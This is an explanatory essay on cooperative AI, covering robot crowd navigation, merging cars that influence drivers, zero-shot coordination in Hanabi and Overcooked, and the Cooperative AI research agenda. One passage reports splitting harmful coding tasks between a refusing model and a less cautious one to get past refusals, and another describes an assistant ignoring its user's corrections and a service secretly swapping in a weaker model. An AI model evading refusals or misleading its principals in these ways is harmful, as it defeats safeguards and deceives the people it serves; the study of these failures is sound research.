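Suppose the robot heads for the space between the two friends. Based on their walk so far, the probability is 0.8 that they will keep straight, leaving the robot half a metre from each, and 0.2 that they will step apart, leaving it a metre from each. Counting only the robot's distance from each friend, the planner multiplies these probabilities by a factor for each friend, which is 0.40 at half a metre and 0.87 at a metre. For one moment, keeping straight gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.40² ≈ 0.13 and stepping apart gets 0.2 × 0.87² ≈ 0.15. Over three such moments, the weights are about 0.003 and more than 0.08. The planner now predicts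 that a gap will open, so the robot can go.

Trautman's planner starts by expecting people to cooperate with the robot. If somebody keeps coming straight ahead, the measurements gradually outweigh that expectation and the robot goes around her. Trautman rejects planners that simply assume people will give way to whatever the robot does, because that would produce an obnoxious and possibly dangerous robot.

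"Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds: The Case for Cooperation" tested a planner that models how people and a robot make room for each other. The 488 test runs took place in a Caltech dining hall at busy times, when students were crossing between the food counters. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best version of the planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. An advanced planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as that version. A simpler planner that only reacts to nearby obstacles was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

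Part of the best version's improvement came from estimating which counter each person was heading for, rather than from modelling cooperation. Without that estimate, the advantage over the uncooperative planner was about twofold. The robot also used overhead cameras, which a delivery robot on a pavement would not have. The result is still good evidence that a robot in a dense crowd needs some cooperative skill of its own, because the dining hall had no rule about who should step aside.

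### Who goes first

A robot in a crowd can make many small adjustments, but a driver merging into traffic eventually has to go or yield. Suppose two cars meet where two lanes become one. The car that goes first gets 3 points and the car that follows gets 2. If both wait, neither gets any points, and if both go, they crash.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −100, −100 | 3, 2 |
| **A yields** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

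If A assumes the worst, that B will go, its best choice is to yield. If B assumes the same about A, it also yields, and both get 0 points. If each car instead assumes that the other will yield, both go and both lose 100. Either assumption would work well against a car that made the opposite one. Hammond and colleagues treat two self-driving cars on the same road as having nearly the same interests, since a collision would hurt both far more than getting ahead would help either. In the table, the cars' interests differ by a single point, but they still have no way to decide from this which should go.

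Let *p* be the probability that B goes. A's expected payoff is 3(1 − *p*) − 100*p* from going and 2*p* from yielding, so going is better only if *p* is below 3/105, or about 2.9%, which means B must be more than 97% likely to yield. In one equilibrium, each car goes at random with exactly that 2.9% probability, but this does poorly for both. Both cars wait 94% of the time, they crash about once in 1,225 attempts, and each averages less than 0.06 points.

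Traffic rules can settle who goes first. At a four-way stop in the United States, the driver who arrived first has priority. But Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) describes self-driving cars struggling at these junctions. They stop, take a very long time to decide whether to go, and then sometimes set off at the same moment as another car, so they stop again. Human drivers can't tell whether the self-driving car is going. Even with a clear rule, both drivers have to agree on who arrived first, and each has to see that the other agrees.

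Two machines could break the tie with a random delay. If each picks one of ten moments to start, they will pick the same moment one time in ten, and will do so twice in a row one time in a hundred. A random delay is less useful with a human driver, who may take a pause of a few seconds as an invitation to go.

### Planning for the effect on other drivers

A car can also influence what the other driver does. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argued in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that self-driving cars were defensive and hard to read because they predicted where others would go and then planned to stay out of their way. Their planner instead predicts how the driver would respond to each action the car might take, and chooses the one with the best result given that response.

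To predict the response, the researchers modeled the human driver with a reward function, which scores her driving as a weighted sum of its features. They learned the weights from how people drive, assuming that people usually, but not always, choose high-scoring actions. In this model, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to its score. Suppose the car merges in front of a driver, and braking scores 5 points more for her than holding her speed. Braking is then e⁵, or about 148, times as likely, so its probability is 99.3%. That exceeds the 97% threshold in the merge above, so the car should go. If braking scores only 2 points more, its probability is 88%, and the car should wait.

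The 2016 planner produced several tactics that nobody had programmed. The car merged ahead of a driver to make her slow down, blocked two lanes to make her move to a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to get her to go first. In a user study, people drove the other car, and the results suggested that these tactics changed their driving as intended.

For planning, however, Sadigh and colleagues approximated the driver as choosing whichever response scored best for her. That is risky if she hasn't noticed the car. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues added a way for the car to estimate her driving style or how attentive she is by prompting a reaction. For example, the car might inch forward at a junction to see how she responds. This worked significantly better than just watching her. They also found that planning for a driver's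 reactions was more efficient than treating her as a moving obstacle.

The car is less obviously cooperating. An overview of this work in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) describes a leader-follower game, in which the car moves first and the human responds. In the merge, the car then gets 3 points and the driver 2, which is better for both than waiting. But the planner maximises the car's reward, and a driver who has to change lanes because a car is blocking two lanes may gain nothing. Trautman's objection to robots designed on the assumption that everyone will give way applies here less strongly, because this planner models what the driver wants and so doesn't predict that she will give way whatever the car does.

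The influence also wears off. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), people met a car of this kind repeatedly in three driving scenarios, online or in an in-person driving simulation. By the last meeting, online participants passed the car instead of yielding significantly more often than at first, and the 30 in-person drivers got further along the road than at first. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) adds that participants practised without self-driving cars until they consistently reached expert scores, so the change probably wasn't only due to people getting used to the controls.

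The merge game suggests why. Merging in front of a driver depends on her believing that the car will keep going. Once she learns that it brakes whenever she doesn't, she can go first every time and get 3 points instead of 2. If twenty drivers in a row have learned this, the car waits for all twenty. Programming it to be more assertive helps only as long as drivers don't discover that it will still brake to avoid a crash, and no responsible operator would let it crash to convince them otherwise.

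Fining drivers who take a self-driving car's right of way could help where the bluff fails. The car films its surroundings, so it could record these drivers. In the merge game, any fine worth more than 1 point would make yielding the better choice for a driver who expects the car to brake. But passengers and pedestrians might reasonably dislike a fleet of cars that reports people to the police.

### The four capabilities on the road

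Merging is only one of the problems that Dafoe and colleagues use to illustrate understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

A self-driving car has difficulty interpreting a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at her phone. She wants to avoid being hit, but she may not have noticed the car. A planner that models only her preferences, and not what she is aware of, would wrongly predict that she will stop. The car also has to account for local driving conventions and recognise that a driver cutting across several lanes of fast traffic is in a hurry.

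In their examples, cars both receive and send messages. A police officer may wave a car through a junction, and the car has to understand the wave. A car stopped in a narrow car park may need to tell the drivers behind that it is waiting for someone to pull out. Cars of different brands could travel close together in a convoy, or warn each other of debris, if they could exchange messages quickly and precisely. Manufacturers could agree on a standard for messages between cars, but the officer's wave is harder to standardise, and her authority to enforce the rules doesn't help if the car can't tell what she means.

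In the same car park, a driver waiting for a space blocks the cars behind her. She would happily let them pass, but one of them might take the space. Everyone would be better off if the other drivers could credibly commit to leaving it for her. Human strangers can't easily do this, but a company with a thousand identical self-driving cars might, because people could learn how all of them behave by meeting a few. If one car stole a space, it would damage the reputation of the rest.

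The questions about institutions concern whole populations of drivers. They include how to set a congestion charge, and whether a navigation app could improve everyone's journey without giving anyone a reason to stop using the app. Suppose 1,000 drivers commute each morning. The main road always takes 30 minutes, and a shortcut takes 10 minutes plus 0.02 minutes for each car on it. Drivers switch to the shortcut as long as it is faster, until all 1,000 are using it and it also takes 30 minutes. If only 500 used it, it would take 20 minutes, and the average journey would fall to 25 minutes.

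An app could hold the number at 500 by sending each driver down the shortcut every other day. But a driver who ignored these directions could take the shortcut every day and save another five minutes on average, so drivers would tend to stop following the app. A toll that drivers value at 10 minutes would also hold the number at 500, because the shortcut would then count as 20 + 10 = 30 minutes, the same as the main road. The drivers are no better off than before unless they get the toll money back in some form. Like the charging robot that faces a fine, a self-driving car only has to compare its two options, counting the toll as extra minutes.

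### Two conventions and an ambulance

Hammond and colleagues tested what happens when cars have learned different conventions. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on US driving rules and another on Indian ones. In the training material, US drivers moved right to let an emergency vehicle through and Indian drivers moved left. GPT-4 wrote the material as questions and answers, and people checked it.

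In each simulation, an ambulance came up behind the two cars on a two-lane road. A third model, GPT-4 Vision, described the scene in words. Each driving model read the description and chose an action such as "move to right lane". The models had not practised together. The researchers counted a failure whenever the two cars' choices conflicted and blocked the ambulance.

The specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, or 77.5%. A pair of ordinary GPT-3.5 models failed in 2 of 40, or 5%.

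However, the experiment's design nearly guarantees this result. If one car has learned to go right and the other left, they will usually end up in different lanes. The two ordinary models, like Anthropic's sellers, were copies of each other and so were likely to make matching choices. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simple experiment that may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous steering. A regulator could prevent this failure by requiring every car to follow the rules of the country it is in.

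The experiment is more useful as a warning about conventions that no regulator has written down, such as how far a car can creep forward at a junction before it counts as going. Two companies could easily train their cars to follow different conventions without knowing it. Training a car with copies of itself could hide the difference, since the copies would all follow the same convention.

### Fleets with one planner

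Inside an automated warehouse, robots can avoid most of these problems because a single program plans all their movements. The program can, for example, divide the floor into squares and time into seconds, and let each robot reserve the squares it will cross. If robot A has a square at second 12, robot B gets it at second 13 or takes another route. Each robot only has to follow its schedule and report if it falls behind, without predicting what the other will do or showing what it is about to do itself.

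Planning the routes then becomes the hard part. If each robot can move in four directions or wait, ten robots have 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations of moves each second. For a hundred robots, the number has 70 digits. No program can check them all, so a planner might schedule one robot at a time and fit each new route around those already scheduled. The resulting plan may not be the fastest possible, but the robots won't collide unless something goes wrong on the floor.

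Robots can also avoid each other without a central planner if they all run the same avoidance program. Trautman cites research showing that such robots are certain not to collide and travel far more efficiently. Suppose two approaching robots need to move apart by 0.6 metres, and the program has each move 0.3 metres. Each robot can move only half the distance because the other will move the rest. If a robot instead meets a person who is looking the other way, the person won't move, and the two will be 0.3 metres too close.

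Hammond and colleagues describe automated warehouses as highly controlled settings that avoid the most severe risks of many agents acting together. Much of that control depends on keeping out anyone the planner doesn't direct. A worker who walks onto the floor to pick up a dropped box has no reservation, and the planner can't predict where she will step next. Stopping every robot near her is safe and simple, and it loses little time if it happens twice a day. But if people work among the robots for whole shifts, the robots will hardly move, which is the freezing problem again. The warehouse can then mark out separate lanes for people and robots, or use robots that can predict when a person will make room. Separate lanes will rarely be an option for a household robot guided by a vision-language model, because few families would accept them at home.

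## Trained partners that fail with strangers

A household robot has to work with people it never met in training. Researchers call this zero-shot coordination, and self-play, the most successful way of training game-playing programs, turned out to be poor preparation for it. In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. It needs no human examples, and its opponents always match its strength because the copies improve as it does. Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker.

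Those games are contests, in which an opponent's mistakes can only help the agent. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two small games to show how cooperation differs. In both, an agent moves first and a person second. In the contest, the agent goes right, where it is sure of at least 3 points. The person makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent goes left, because the best reply there would earn them both 8. The person replies differently and they get 1, the worst result in the game.

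*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) also points out that self-play runs out of new experience sooner in cooperative tasks than in competitive ones. In a contest, each copy of the agent gets more reward by finding a weakness in the other, so training keeps producing new situations. Once two cooperating copies have found a convention that works, neither gains by trying a different one alone.

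### Ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a simple game to show the problem. Two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they score the points it is worth, and otherwise they score nothing. Nine of the levers look identical and are worth 1 point each. The tenth is worth 0.9.

Two copies in self-play soon settle by chance on one of the nine 1-point levers and then earn 1 point every time. A second company can train its own pair the same way, with equal success. But if an agent from one pair plays with an agent from the other, they will pull the same lever only if both pairs happened to settle on it, so they earn 1/9, or about 0.11 points, on average.

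Strangers do much better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can single out.

| Partner | Self-play agent earns | Agent that pulls the 0.9 lever earns |
|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| A separately trained agent of the same kind | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| An agent of the other kind | 0 | 0 |

Self-play would never choose the 0.9 lever, since two copies can always do better. Hu and colleagues' alternative, other-play, changes the training. The agent still plays with a copy of itself, but before each game the program shuffles the labels of anything interchangeable, separately for each copy. One copy's lever 3 may be the other's lever 7. The 0.9 lever is unlike the rest, so it keeps its label. If the agent pulls it with probability *q* and otherwise pulls one of the nine, its expected reward is

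0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9

This comes to 0.11 at *q* = 0, 0.25 at *q* = 0.5 and 0.9 at *q* = 1, so the best choice is to pull the 0.9 lever every time.

As the last row of the table shows, this helps only if the partner's designers used a similar method. Hu and colleagues ask which training method independent designers should agree on if they can't agree on the strategies themselves. Agreeing on a method is less demanding than agreeing on a whole protocol, as rival companies would in the meeting Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagined, but it still relies on the designers, not the agents, to reach an agreement.

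### Private signals in a card game

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players score up to 25 points by building five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in the right order. The game ends if they play three wrong cards. Each player sees everyone's cards except her own, so she depends on a limited supply of hints about colour or rank.

Self-play agents turn the hints into a private code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell the partner to play the first card from the left. In one pairing of separately trained agents, one agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and the other took it to mean "play your second card".

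Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods. They compared the agents' average scores when paired with their training partners and when paired with other agents trained by the same method.

| Training method | With its training partner | With a separately trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
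| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods look equal if you compare only the first column. Card prediction, an extra exercise in which the agent learns to tell whether each of its cards is playable, helped slightly more than other-play. It probably makes agents rely more on the information a hint gives about the cards and less on a code.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two bots. They averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games with the bot trained with other-play and card prediction, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with a leading self-play bot. The self-play bot had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random start of their training, so doing well with separately trained agents does not guarantee doing well with people. An earlier bot, which programmers wrote by hand to suit human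 players, had averaged about 15 with people.

Other-play needs a list of which parts of a task are interchangeable. Such a list is easy to write for Hanabi, because swapping two colours doesn't change the rules, but nobody can supply one for a kitchen or a street. People also use labels that other-play ignores. For example, if the levers were numbered, many people would probably pull number 1.

### Two cooks

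Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* to study cooperation with people. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, pour it into a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The cooks can't talk to each other. The five kitchens cause different problems. One is so cramped that the cooks bump into each other, and another has a counter down the middle, so neither can make soup alone.

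The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and used half of them to train a program that copies human moves. They then trained an agent to work well with this program. For comparison, they trained one agent by self-play and another in a small group of agents that all learned together.

The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with a second model of human play, built from the other half of the recordings. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot. It would wait there for its partner to collect the soup while the partner was filling the bottom pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it kept walking in one direction and colliding with people until they gave way.

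Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each paired with one type of agent. Across the kitchens, the agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than both of the others. It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the better of the other agents in the remaining two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned the self-play agent's habits and worked around them. The researchers had discarded 41 games from this analysis, many because the person was mainly getting in the agent's way. With these games included, the lead over the self-play agent narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

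The crude human model sometimes repeated the same useless move until a hand-written rule made it do something random, and it never adapted to its partner. Training with it may have helped the agent because it resembled a person, or just because its erratic play exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, but later experiments made it more plausible.

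### Training with many partners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues found that an agent can learn to work with people without any human examples if its training partners differ enough. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, starts with 32 separate runs of self-play, which can arrive at different conventions. From each run they save the agent at three stages: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A new agent then learns to play well with all 96 saved agents. They no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

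In a study where 114 people each played 20 one-minute games, the new agent delivered more soups than agents trained by self-play, in a group, or with a human model. People also preferred it to each of the other agents. One participant complained that some partners got "'stuck' until I moved out of their way". The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the human-model method, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues did.

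The agent needed to train with some partners that played badly. Training with only fully trained partners cut its average from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7 with a simulated human, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. An agent trained only with experts hasn't learned how to act when its partner stands still, as the people in the study often did.

The choice of training partners can be improved further. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people, including one agent trained on a deliberately diverse set of conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, that agent was the only one to beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner, though narrowly (*p* = 0.045).

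However, Strouse and colleagues' training partners all learned from the same reward, so they differed in strategy and skill but not in their goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who prefers to cook with tomatoes in a kitchen that also has onions. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play ignored this preference and added onions to the tomato soup, which made it worthless. Training the agent with more partners that had the same goal would not have prevented this.

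### Training in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had suggested that self-play might work better if a single agent had to learn many kitchens. Jha and colleagues tried this by training an agent only with a copy of itself, but in a constantly changing kitchen. A program took the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, placed the pots, onions, dishes and serving counters at random, and sometimes rotated the result. It could generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. The researchers kept the five standard kitchens out of the training.

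A convention like "wait at the third square from the left" is useless if the pot is somewhere else in the next game. Training in kitchens that change from game to game favors habits that work anywhere, such as getting out of a partner's way. In simulation, agents trained this way worked better with separately trained partners in the five standard kitchens than agents that had trained in those kitchens. In 100 new kitchens, the agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero, including those that had trained with many partners.

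Eighty people then played in two of the hardest standard kitchens, 40 in each. The agent trained in many kitchens had not trained in either of these, but it scored significantly higher than the Fictitious Co-Play agent, which had trained in the kitchen where it was tested. It scored lower than the E3T agent, which had also trained in the test kitchen. The E3T method adds random moves to the training partner's play and teaches the agent to predict what its partner will do.

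People nevertheless rated the agents trained in many kitchens as better partners than the E3T agent. They found the basic version the most adaptable and the least frustrating, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suspect that stepping aside and following its partner's lead lowered its score, because it would follow even a bad plan. Which agent is better depends on what its principal wants. A restaurant might choose the one that delivers more soup, but a family would probably prefer a kitchen robot that is easier to work with.

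When the researchers combined the two remedies by adding E3T's random partner to training in many kitchens, the average score with strangers in the standard kitchens fell from about 131 to 28. They think the combination would need a larger network and longer training.

Training in varied surroundings can't remove a convention that works in all of them, such as keeping left in every corridor. The generated kitchens also shared wall patterns and a single recipe, so they don't show how the agent would cope with a new kind of task.

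### From games to deployed agents

These experiments show that an agent's results with its own copies can be almost useless for predicting its results with strangers, which is a good reason to test any agent with people and with partners its developers didn't train before relying on it. The experiments don't show how common the failure is among deployed agents. A language model learns from human writing, so it starts out with many human conventions that a self-play agent would have to find by luck. It can also talk to its partner, and one sentence, such as "I'll take the top pot", would have prevented some of the failures in the kitchen. Whether language models that work in pairs use this advantage is a separate question.

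A rule such as "walk clockwise" would be enough for two robots in the ring-shaped kitchen, but a robot working with a person who doesn't know the rule has to notice which way she is walking and go the same way.

The games also make cooperation easier than it often is in practice, because both players always earn the same points. They last only about a minute, which leaves little time for trust to build or break down.

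### Imitate, then commit

*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) considers longer relationships between parties with different preferences. In its example, a team leader, Alice, brings an AI assistant into her team. The assistant keeps sending terse updates despite her corrections. It also assigns work unfairly to colleagues who have told it about personal constraints, so they stop sharing this information. The assistant doesn't ask for it, perhaps because it learned from conversations between people, in which colleagues had no reason to hold it back. Alice eventually stops using the assistant.

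In their mathematical model, two parties play the same game for a fixed number of rounds, and each knows only its own payoffs. An agent has records of how members of a group dealt with each other, and must learn to work with a new member. The theory makes two assumptions about the group.

The first is consistency, meaning that each member does nearly as well as any single fixed action would have done against the same moves by the other party. The shortfall is called regret, and a consistent member keeps its average regret close to zero, whoever it meets. Suppose a charging robot cooperates for ten rounds with a partner that also cooperates, and earns 30 points. Constant defection would have earned 50 against the same ten moves, so the robot's regret is 20, or 2 per round.

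The second assumption, compatibility, is that when two members meet, they do about as well as they would in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both of them. Suppose each gets 2 points if both choose A, 1 point if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Two members who are only consistent could stay at B forever, because neither gains by switching alone, while two compatible members would reach A.

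Neither assumption is enough by itself. Members who are consistent but not compatible may have settled on bad outcomes, so their records contain nothing better to learn. Members who are compatible but not consistent may recognise each other by an arbitrary opening sequence of moves, or handshake, and spend the rest of the game punishing anyone who gets a single move wrong. A newcomer would have to imitate a member perfectly from beginning to end.

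Perfect imitation takes an enormous amount of data, because what a person does next may depend on everything that has happened so far. If two players have two actions each, a round can go four ways, and every extra round multiplies the number of possible histories by four. There are about a million histories after ten rounds and about a trillion after twenty. If people can respond to each history arbitrarily, an imitator has to guess whenever it meets one that is missing from its records. Real behaviour is more regular, so imitation often works better in practice than in this worst case.

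With both assumptions in place, the agent can stop imitating early:

1. It uses the records to learn how members behave in the first few rounds.
2. It plays those rounds as a member would, which includes any handshake, and notes how often each combination of moves occurs.
3. From these counts, it works out a fixed way of playing to which the partner's best reply is worth at least as much, on average, as what the partner has been getting.
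4. It plays that way for all the remaining rounds.

In the game with A and B, the pair reaches A in the opening rounds, and the agent then commits to A. A partner that tries B gets 0 instead of 2, so a consistent partner will return to A. The agent doesn't need to know how members of the group usually react to a slip in round 40. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) call the committed phase "coercive", although its purpose is to protect the partner's payoff.

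The amount of data now depends on the length of the opening rather than of the whole interaction. With *N* actions, *m* opening rounds, *S* possible sets of preferences and *K* recorded interactions, the loss from imperfect imitation is at most

*N*^(2(*m*+1)) × *S* × *m*² × log *K* / *K*

on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. This still grows exponentially with *m*. With two actions, two sets of preferences and five opening rounds, ten million records give a limit of 0.33, and a hundred million bring it down to about 0.04. These are guarantees for the worst case, and far fewer records may be enough in practice. Loftin and colleagues also show that some groups leave no way around learning the handshake. A newcomer who gets it wrong may never find out what the partner wants.

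The theory sets a low standard for social dilemmas. Two charging robots that always defect count as compatible, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. Consistency even rules out lasting cooperation in these dilemmas, because the calculation of regret leaves out how the partner would have retaliated against defection.

The model covers only two parties and measures success by the partner's payoff, on the expectation that the agent will usually do well too. It also assumes that people keep adjusting to whatever the agent does. The drivers who learned that a self-driving car would always brake did adjust, but Alice's colleagues might just stay annoyed. Neither paper tests the strategy on people or language models. The records must also include each member's preferences as well as their moves. A company may have years of messages between its employees but will rarely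 have a reliable record of what each of them wanted.

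## The argument for building cooperation into AI, and the objections

By 2020, researchers had studied cooperation in pricing programs, cars, card games and simulated kitchens, but mostly in separate fields with separate vocabularies. In 2020 and 2021, some of them argued that cooperation should be its own research subject and that developers should deliberately build the ability to cooperate into AI agents.

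### From scattered work to a research programme

Dafoe and colleagues first drafted their agenda in August 2019 and released it in December 2020, for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They didn't claim the problem was new. Researchers had simulated groups of interacting programs since the 1970s, and in 1997 the computer scientist Sarit Kraus had urged them to study agents with partly conflicting interests as well as teams with a single goal.

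Dafoe and colleagues objected to how much attention machine-learning research gave to pure conflict. They sorted papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" and counted how often different fields cited each kind. In machine-learning papers, 10 to 15% of citations to work on multiple agents were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other research on multiple agents. Keywords are a crude way to sort papers, and even 15% is a small share. But many of the field's most famous results, in chess, Go and two-player poker, came from contests in which an agent can't gain anything by cooperating.

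They also argued for starting early, because cooperation depends on shared vocabularies, precedents and protocols, which are hard to change once many agents rely on them. For example, if the first shopping agents can only exchange take-it-or-leave-it offers, later, more skilful agents may have to do the same to deal with them.

The same year, Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation*, asked the US government to fund a research programme on the subject. They wanted to extend the approach of Rosenschein and Zlotkin, who had proposed that designers agree on the rules before their agents meet. The new rules would have to work under changing conditions, without a central authority and with incomplete knowledge of what people want. Even the preferences of the person an agent works for can be hard to work out. An agent that learns them by watching her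 finds out that she eats candy bars, but not that she thinks she should go to the gym tomorrow. It isn't obvious which of these the agent should act on.

In May 2021, Dafoe, Gillian Hadfield and four others made the case to a wider scientific readership in a *Nature* comment, *Cooperative AI*, which called on scientists to rethink AI as "deeply social". They thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), a summary from the Cheriton School of Computer Science, which is part of one co-author's university.

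Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, reviewed the comment in his newsletter. He agreed with its goals but was unsure about the method it favoured, which was to let many agents learn together by trial and error. He could imagine that fine-tuning a large language model to be cooperative, using people's judgments of its behaviour, would work better. He also mentioned the Cooperative AI Foundation, a new nonprofit that supported this research.

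In 2025 the foundation published the report by Hammond and colleagues, which presented the subject as a matter of risk. The 2020 agenda was mainly about which capabilities agents need, while Hammond and colleagues examined how groups of agents fail and the mechanisms involved, such as private information or a small fault that spreads through a network. They also counted unwanted cooperation as a failure, and deliberately left out most of the potential benefits of many agents working together.

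### The argument in four steps

The case for building cooperation into AI agents comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI agents will increasingly act where their results depend on people and on other agents.
2. If each agent pursues only its own principal's goal, the parties will miss gains that they could have had together.
3. An agent that is good at tasks it does alone will not necessarily be good at cooperating.
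4. Developers should therefore build the ability to cooperate into agents, and test for it.

The first premise is a forecast that groups of advanced AI agents will become common. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues described such groups as still rare. They expected this to change because agents that act without waiting for a person have a competitive advantage, and because software is easy to copy, so a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of copies. By July 2026, *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) discussed workers who each direct a team of AI agents. One example is Gas Town, which runs a fleet of coding agents. Cooperation is easier to arrange when the agents share one owner, though, because one program can plan for all of them, as in an automated warehouse.

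The second premise is partly mathematical. Given the payoffs in the charging game, two robots that each maximise their own score will both lose out. How often real situations have such payoffs is an empirical question. We can't settle it from the count of 144 simple games, which covers the games that are possible rather than the ones people and machines actually play. Dafoe and colleagues say only that they believe pure conflict is relatively rare in the real world. Selfish agents also do no harm in some situations, such as the telephone auction where each carrier's best bid is its true cost.

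The third premise is entirely empirical, and it may be true of one generation of models but not the next. The Hanabi programs support it for self-play agents, because they scored almost 24 points with copies of themselves but fewer than 3 with unfamiliar partners. The premise needs separate evidence for language models.

The three premises don't quite establish the recommendation to build the ability to cooperate into AI agents. The recommendation also assumes that outside rules couldn't achieve the same result more easily, and that agents with this ability would do more good than harm. The recommendation to test agents together needs less support, because a test can also reveal harmful combinations. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers divided harmful coding tasks between a capable model that tends to refuse harmful requests and a weaker model that refuses less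 often. The pair succeeded 43% of the time, while each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. To test their agents together, companies would have to share products they may prefer to keep secret, so Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help arrange the tests.

### Agents that serve their users faithfully

Someone might object that the second premise is about the wrong problem. If every agent did exactly what its principal wanted, any remaining conflict would be between people, who already have courts, markets and elections to deal with it.

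In the service-quality game in the first section, two agents that cared almost entirely about quality still ended up at quality 0, which shows that good intentions may not be enough. A second example from Conitzer and Oesterheld concerns two charitable funds run by AI, each with $10,000 left to give. Each fund values a dollar spent on fighting climate change at 2 points, on cleaning up its own town at 3 points and, we assume, on the other town at 0. The table shows the results in thousands of points.

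| | Fund 2 gives to climate | Fund 2 gives to its town |
|---|---|---|
| **Fund 1 gives to climate** | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| **Fund 1 gives to its town** | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Two perfectly faithful agents would each give to their own town and get 30, although both could have had 40.

Now suppose the agents can read each other's code. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that gives to climate 1% of the time without checking anything. The other 99% of the time, it simulates the other fund's program and copies what that program does. If both funds use it, each simulation contains another simulation, but each level has a 1% chance of ending the chain by giving to climate. The chain ends after about 100 levels on average, every level above copies the gift, and both funds get 40. If Fund 2 switches to a program that always gives to its own town, Fund 1 will give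 to climate only 1% of the time. Fund 2 then gets 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 30 = 30.2 on average instead of 40, so it has no reason to switch.

The agents that get 40 do better than the ones that get 30 because they can make a conditional commitment that the other side can check, not because they are more faithful. This remains mostly theory, because few companies would publish their agents' code and running a large language model inside itself a hundred times would be very expensive.

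A single agent could also serve all the parties, which would replace the conflict between agents with a choice made by one agent. That agent would still need a way to weigh the parties' wishes. Hammond and colleagues cite a finding that the standard way of training a language model on many people's preferences amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for each place in a ranking. Suppose five neighbours share an agent that picks the day for a street party. Three prefer Monday, then Tuesday, then Friday. Two prefer Tuesday, then Friday, then Monday. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, Tuesday beats Monday by 7 points to 6, although most of the neighbours prefer Monday. The three Monday supporters therefore have a reason to mislead the agent, even if it serves everyone faithfully, because if they falsely rank Tuesday last, Monday wins with 6 points to Friday's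 5 and Tuesday's 4.

Part of the objection still holds. Hammond and colleagues accept that agents can do less to improve the outcome when their principals' aims are badly at odds. A faithful agent that was clever enough might also work out for itself that cooperating would serve its principal best. Whether agents will become that clever without special training is an empirical question.

### Paying for good behaviour

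Economists' standard way of getting selfish people to work well together is to pay them for results. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen want to do the same with AI. They recommend thinking of an agent as a strategic, rational player that wants the highest payment for the least cost, and they expect this description to become more accurate as models improve.

In their main example, a user asks an AI service for a sensitive piece of work, such as a summary of medical records. The service secretly chooses which model will write it. Suppose a weak model costs the provider 1 cent and produces a good summary half the time, while a strong model costs 5 cents and produces one 90% of the time. At a flat price of 10 cents, the provider earns 9 cents with the weak model and 5 cents with the strong one, so it uses the weak one. If the user instead pays *b* cents, but only for a good summary, the strong model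 is at least as profitable when

0.9*b* − 5 ≥ 0.5*b* − 1, which gives *b* ≥ 10.

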